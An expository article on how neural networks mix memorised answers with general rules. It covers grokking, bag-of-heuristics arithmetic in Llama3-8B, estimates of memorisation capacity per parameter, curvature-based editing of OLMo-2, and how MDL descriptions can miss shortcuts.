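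In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark estimated how many different linear functions a network effectively uses by checking how straight the line between two inputs remained after passing through the network. Their measure fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. On an XOR task, however, it fell, rose and fell again as the network switched between two solutions that both generalised. Someone who saw only the network's correct answers would have missed the switch.

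The role of penalties is also less clear than the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues suggest. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites a case of grokking without any explicit penalty and calls the question disputed.

### Memorising and generalising at once

Grokking may suggest that a network either memorises or generalises, but it can do both. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained networks on modular addition after replacing some of the correct answers with wrong ones, and found four outcomes:

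- **Coexistence:** the network learns to add and also memorises the wrong answers.
- **Partial inversion:** it learns to add and memorises only some of the wrong answers.
- **Full inversion:** it learns to add and memorises none of them.
- **Memorisation:** it memorises everything and doesn't generalise.

The memorised list and the rule coexisted without any explicit penalty, and full inversion was common once the researchers added one. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports that removing the relevant neurons can reduce memorisation in such networks, which suggests that the list and the rule use at least partly different parts of the network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks memorised wrong answers faster than right ones, especially when few answers were wrong.

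A network in the coexistence phase is close to a literal case of a rule with a list of exceptions. In full inversion, however, applying MDL to the training data gives a poor description of the network. A lossless description has to list every wrong answer in the data, but the network gives the right answer in those cases and has no such list. A description of a network should therefore take its exceptions from the network's own outputs.

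### Arithmetic with many partial rules

Language models trained on ordinary text may do arithmetic without using either a single rule or a full list of answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the text, and the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of these layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

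Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

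They assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic and then tested the types by ablation. Removing the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. For a given problem, removing neurons whose heuristics applied to it did much more damage than removing the same number whose heuristics didn't. Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more applicable heuristic neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons boosted the correct answer less.

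Nikankin and colleagues also looked for signs that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, the way a rule replaces memorised cases in grokking. They examined Pythia-6.9B from the earliest checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic and found that it already used the heuristics. The final set of heuristics developed gradually, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

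A bag of heuristics takes more bits to describe than a rule but fewer than a table. There are 501,501 pairs of whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, and listing their sums takes about 5 million bits. "Add the numbers" takes a few dozen bits, plus a list of the model's mistakes. If we assume that each of 3,200 heuristic neurons takes 30 bits to describe, the bag takes about 96,000 bits. When MDL is applied to the outputs alone, "add the numbers" is therefore the shortest description unless the model made a very large number of mistakes. But that description doesn't predict that removing certain neurons will reduce accuracy more on problems with answers between 150 and 180 than on others.

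A large set of heuristics can therefore be the mechanism. A mechanism does not have to be short or elegant, and the ablations show that these neurons help cause the answers. Whether "bag" is the right word is less certain, because the heuristics may be organised in a way that Nikankin and colleagues did not detect. They defined the types of heuristic themselves and counted a neuron as belonging to a type if the overlap between the problems that activated it and the problems that fit the type exceeded 0.6. They also warn that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

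In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that language models use trigonometry to do addition, which sounds much more like the clock algorithm than a set of heuristics. The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron whose activation depends on a number's position on a circle of ten points would respond to particular last digits, so on its own it would look like a heuristic about remainders. If most of the heuristics were parts of a few circles, a description of the circles would be shorter than a list of neurons and would predict more.

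### How much a network can store

Counting bits can sometimes rule out a stored table, but this requires an estimate of how much a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to describe. After training, they used the model's predictions as a code and calculated how many bits each sequence then took. The reduction from 704 is the number of bits the model had memorised about that sequence.

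As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in the main comparison had 6.86 million parameters and stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 complete sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorised data.

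Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of weights added to existing models, and reported a lower bound of 2.00 for one of them. Some of its runs with large datasets gave zero because the measure doesn't count sequences that the adapter has only partly learned. All these figures, including 3.6, depend on the network, the data and the length of training.

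Even so, these estimates are precise enough to show that Llama3-8B has room for the table of sums up to 1,000. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the table would need about 1.4 million parameters, less than 0.02 per cent of the model's 8 billion. Storage limits therefore can't rule out that the model stores the table, and experiments like those of Nikankin and colleagues are needed to find out whether it does.

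On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation by comparing the model with a larger reference model trained on much more data. If encoding a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model alone and 60 bits with both models, the smaller model has memorised 40 bits about that passage. The reference model corresponds to the rule, and the memorised bits to the exceptions. If the reference model has also memorised the passage, the calculation will count some of the smaller model's memorisation as generalisation.

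Morris and colleagues found that models memorised text until they reached capacity and then began to generalise, perhaps because they had to share information between examples to save space. They call this grokking, but lack of space can't explain the grokking in modular arithmetic. The smaller networks of DeMoss and colleagues learned the rule even though they had room to memorise their training answers. They have about 197,000 weights, not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back. At 3.5 bits per weight, they could store nearly forty times the 17,400 bits in those answers, and even at 0.8 bits per weight, they could store about nine times as much.

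### How a network stores a list

Knowing that a network stores a list of answers doesn't explain how it stores them. The network with a hundred hidden units, one for each pair of digits, is the easiest case to understand, but trained networks can store answers much more compactly.

Answers that fail together when a neuron is removed need not come from a general rule. The blog post *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* gives the example of a three-by-three table with rows 1 1 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1. One neuron is active for the four corners and another for the top two entries in the middle column, and the sum of the two gives all nine answers. Removing the corner neuron makes all four corner answers wrong, although the table follows no general rule.

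The post reports that networks trained on larger random tables could store about 2 bits per parameter, with the solution spread over all the neurons. The author's best construction stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, so it could not explain exactly how the trained networks worked.

A public challenge in 2026 asked people to close a similar gap. The task is to store random labels for pairs of tokens by writing a network's weights without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. When the networks had to get 90 per cent of the labels right, the organisers' construction stored just over a tenth as many labelled pairs as trained networks of the same size. The construction also seemed to work differently, since it identified a label by which neurons were inactive, while the trained networks appeared to use active ones.

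This is a small version of Lillicrap and Kording's test, which a description passes if it is good enough to let someone write the network directly. For random labels, the shortest description of the function is the list, which every participant in the challenge already has. They lack an account of how the weights encode the list, and knowing its length does not provide one.

### Separating memorised from shared weights

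If memorised cases and general rules use different directions in the weights, researchers might be able to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

A memorised example usually has high curvature in some direction, because a small change in that direction is enough to spoil the memorised answer. But different examples depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one input in 100,000 and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is only 0.01, a hundredth of the average for a direction with a curvature of 1 on every input. Averaged over a large dataset, directions used for memorised examples should therefore look flat compared with directions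 that many inputs share.

Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices into rank-one pieces and estimated the average curvature of each. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They edited three late feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. For comparison, they tried deleting pieces with small singular values, and they tried BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove.

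| | Original | Curvature | Singular values | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

The curvature edit removed most recitation, including recitation of quotations that weren't used to choose the settings. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, so ordinary text takes about a quarter of a bit more per token to encode. Deleting small singular values worked about as well in this model, so the results don't show that curvature is the only good guide. In a smaller model, though, the curvature edit removed noticeably more of the quotations.

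Merullo and colleagues' experiment with images is more revealing. They trained a classifier after giving 10 per cent of its training images random labels. The edit reduced the share of those images for which it gave the memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share for which it gave the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Evidently, the network could apply its general method to most of the randomly labelled images once the stored answer was gone. This supports "rule with exceptions" as a description of how the classifier works, as well as of its outputs.

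The division was less clear in language models. After the edit, OLMo kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on questions that came with a text containing the answer. It kept 74 to 86 per cent on recalling facts, and the edit impaired recall of rare facts much more than common ones. On mathematics that relied on arithmetic, it kept 66 to 74 per cent. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

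The loss of arithmetic is consistent with models adding by many narrow heuristics, but Merullo and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish this. A precise trigonometric method could also depend on directions that few inputs use. A direction with low average curvature is specialised, but it may belong either to a list of memorised cases or to a rule that the model seldom uses.

### Shortcuts

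A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs without following the structure of the task. For example, the networks that Mendelson and Belinkov studied tended to classify one sentence as following from another whenever the two shared all their words.

Someone using MDL to describe such a network could easily leave out the shortcut. Suppose the short description is "it answers yes if the second sentence follows from the first", and adding "or if all the words match" takes 50 more bits. In 1,000 familiar pairs of sentences, the shortcut might change only two answers. Listing those two errors takes about 19 bits, so leaving out the shortcut saves 31 bits. If the shortcut changes 300 answers in 1,000 new pairs, listing the errors takes about 876 bits, and leaving it out makes the description 826 bits longer. MDL favours the wrong description on the familiar data because those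 data contain almost no evidence about the shortcut.

The opposite mistake is to accept an account that is too simple. The account "the network outputs 'yes' whenever all the words match" is short, but it may omit other things the network does to judge sentences, and few familiar pairs may reveal the omission. The remedy for both mistakes is to collect inputs on which the shortcut and the proper rule disagree before comparing the lengths of the accounts.

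### Finding what the short account omits

A researcher can test for memorised cases by holding out some combinations from training while keeping their parts in it. With the table of digits, the researcher would train a network on 80 of the pairs and test it on the other 20, with every row and column appearing often enough in training to determine its list entry. A network that had only memorised the 80 answers would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of guessing the other 20 correctly. If someone else trained the model, the researcher may have to construct combinations that are very unlikely to be in its training data, such as sums of long random numbers.

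A network that passes this test can apply a rule to new cases, but it may still look up the answers to old ones, as a network in the coexistence phase does for its wrong answers. The researcher should therefore run the same interventions on trained and held-out pairs. If changing a(3) shifts the answers to the held-out pairs in that row but not to the trained ones, the network probably uses the rule for the held-out pairs and stored answers for the trained ones.

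To test for shortcuts, the researcher should vary the superficial cue separately from the correct answer. In the sentence task, this requires pairs with and without complete word overlap, and each group must include pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and pairs where it doesn't. If the network's answers change with the overlap when the correct answer stays the same, the description has to include overlap.

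Finally, the report on a network should include the residue (the cases that the short account gets wrong). It should state how many there are, how many bits they take to list, which inputs they came from, and whether they form a pattern. Ten exceptions scattered over the table of digits take about 100 bits to list. If they fill a single row, naming the row and listing its ten digits takes about 37 bits, and this shorter description suggests that the network treats that row differently. But if the rule's answers for that row are all wrong by the same amount, the network may have no exceptions there, because correcting one entry in the list a would remove all ten errors.
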